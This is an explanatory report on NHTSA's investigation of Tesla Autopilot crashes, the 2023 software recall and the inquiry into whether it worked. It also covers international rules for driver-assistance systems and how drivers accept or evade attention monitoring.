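NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes involving stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes in all. Many were someone else's fault, lacked good data or did not involve Autopilot, but 467 fitted one of three patterns. In 211 the Tesla hit something in front of it, in 145 it lost grip on a slippery road, and in 111 the driver accidentally overrode Autopilot.

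Of those 211 crashes, 109 had data on how long the hazard was in view. In 59 of those, an attentive driver could have seen it for at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA also had records of drivers' reactions in 135 incidents, and in 82% of them the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Autopilot's checks on their attention. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined "a weak driver engagement system" with few limits on how drivers could use Autopilot.

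Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed in December 2023 to recall 2,031,220 cars, nearly all of those it had sold in the United States. The remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers cancel the steering without realising | An optional setting that cancels the cruise control too, so that the car slows noticeably |
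| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and similar controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after they switch it on |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car can use its cabin camera |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y |

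The suspension was the only new enforced limit. In 2017 the NTSB had asked Tesla to block Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, but Tesla instead made the car check the driver more strictly there. Safety researcher Phil Koopman said Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy", according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, of the same three types as before. When its engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in warning timing between the old and new software. The setting that made accidental overrides more noticeable was off by default in cars that got the update after sale, and drivers could change it while driving.

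The 20 crashes don't show whether the recall worked. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types in roughly the year before September 2023. At that rate, there would have been about 80 in the four and a half months after the recall began. But the count of 20 was preliminary, and cars received the software at different times. Tesla also learns mainly of crashes in which an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police report.

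NHTSA asked for the data needed to settle the question: weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update, and the number of warnings, strikes and suspensions. Because the software reached cars gradually, researchers could compare updated cars with others in the same week, which would reduce the effect of weather and traffic. They would still have to check whether the first cars to get the update differed from the rest.

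Those figures are not public. Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that about 99% of the recalled cars had the remedy by the end of 2025, so few cars without it remain for comparison, except in the old data. NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a result.

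The inquiry doesn't cover Full Self-Driving. Claims Journal reports that, besides the visibility investigation, NHTSA is investigating more than 50 reports that the system broke traffic laws, some involving crashes.

### Current rules

The UN regulation took effect in September 2024. Countries that apply it must approve a system before carmakers can sell it. Besides limiting inattention, the regulation bars manufacturers from describing a system in ways that mislead customers. The system may not assist above the country's highest speed limit, and drivers can't set it to stay a fixed amount above the posted limit.

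UNECE's original text left rules on hands-free driving and on manoeuvres started by the car to be added later. UNECE has since adopted a second major set of amendments that covers both, according to its *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), a car may start manoeuvres such as overtaking with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and with hands on the wheel elsewhere. UNECE describes a further proposal, scheduled for a vote in November 2026, that would let cars omit hands-on requests on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 kilometres an hour.

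The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects that the main safeguard checks only whether drivers are looking ahead. Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but worried that the changes brought Level 2 systems too close to automated driving, according to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

China is writing its own national standard. At the same meeting, in January 2026, its representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the group drafting the amendments replied that the amendments added new uses and weren't meant to correct safety problems. That didn't answer the question, since a regulator would want to know how the first version had worked before letting cars do more.

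Regulation in the United States works mostly after the fact. Carmakers certify their own cars, report certain crashes and recall cars with safety defects. The country had no federal requirement for effective driver monitoring in Level 2 cars in March 2026, when the NTSB asked for one. ETSC points out that the American system at least produces crash data. Europe has stricter rules, but no central agency there collects such reports, so it has less information about whether the rules work.

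Euro NCAP, a European safety-rating programme, relies on publicity. Its 2026 protocol counts driver monitoring towards a car's rating, but a manufacturer can legally sell a car that scores badly. IIHS cannot block such sales either, although carmakers often change their designs to improve their ratings.

### Annoyance, evasion and new reliance

IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) suggests that strict safeguards would not drive away carmakers' customers. In a national survey of more than 1,000 drivers, most said they would be comfortable with a steering-wheel sensor, a camera that watched their hands or one that watched their face. More drivers preferred hands-on lane centring than hands-free. Among drivers who wanted lane centring, those who preferred hands-on or had no preference were more willing to buy a car with the hands-on version (about two-thirds) than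 one with the hands-free version (fewer than half). Of those who preferred hands-free, more than three-quarters would buy either.

The title of the IIHS article slightly overstates the finding, because people can be comfortable with a camera without wanting one. People also accept a safeguard more easily in a questionnaire than on the road, where many owners who had experienced a lockout found it annoying. Still, the surveys give little evidence that most customers would reject monitoring.

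Averages also hide the drivers most likely to need safeguards. Some drivers who preferred hands-free steering said it would give them more opportunity to do other things. A carmaker that designed its safeguards to please these drivers would weaken their protection.

A stronger objection is that drivers will evade the limits or do something worse. Some Tesla owners have hung weights on the wheel, and NBC News reported that others had avoided monitoring by wearing sunglasses or blocking the camera. One answer is to make the system unavailable when it can't monitor the driver, as the UN regulation does at the moment the driver tries to switch the system on. That stops drivers from using the system while hiding from the camera, but it may also shut out an honest driver who wears sunglasses.

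Locked-out drivers can also keep using their phones while steering by hand. Owners reported texting much less with the automation off, which suggests that many would put the phone down. For those who didn't, each text would be more dangerous because the car would no longer be steering itself.

Drowsy drivers are the hardest case, because a lockout leaves a tired person to drive without help, while keeping the automation on relies on a tired person to supervise it. Tesla reportedly chose to rely on automation in a 2025 update, with the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". Representative Krishnamoorthi objected that this encourages people to use the system just when they are less able to supervise it. He is right about the supervision, but the risk should be compared with that of the same tired person driving without the system. Whether or not the automation stays on, the car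 could tell the driver to stop and rest, and direct them to a safe place.

Users can also come to rely on the safeguards themselves. In the 2022 survey, the drivers most comfortable with monitoring tended to say they would feel safer knowing the car was checking on them. IIHS takes this as a reason to explain the purpose of monitoring to customers. But a driver who feels safer because of monitoring may also wait for the alert before looking up.

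Shorter time limits reduce the harm from this kind of reliance but don't prevent the reliance itself. A driver who treats a five-second limit as permission can look away for almost five seconds, glance up and look away again, unless the car adds up the glances away from the road, as the NTSB recommended.
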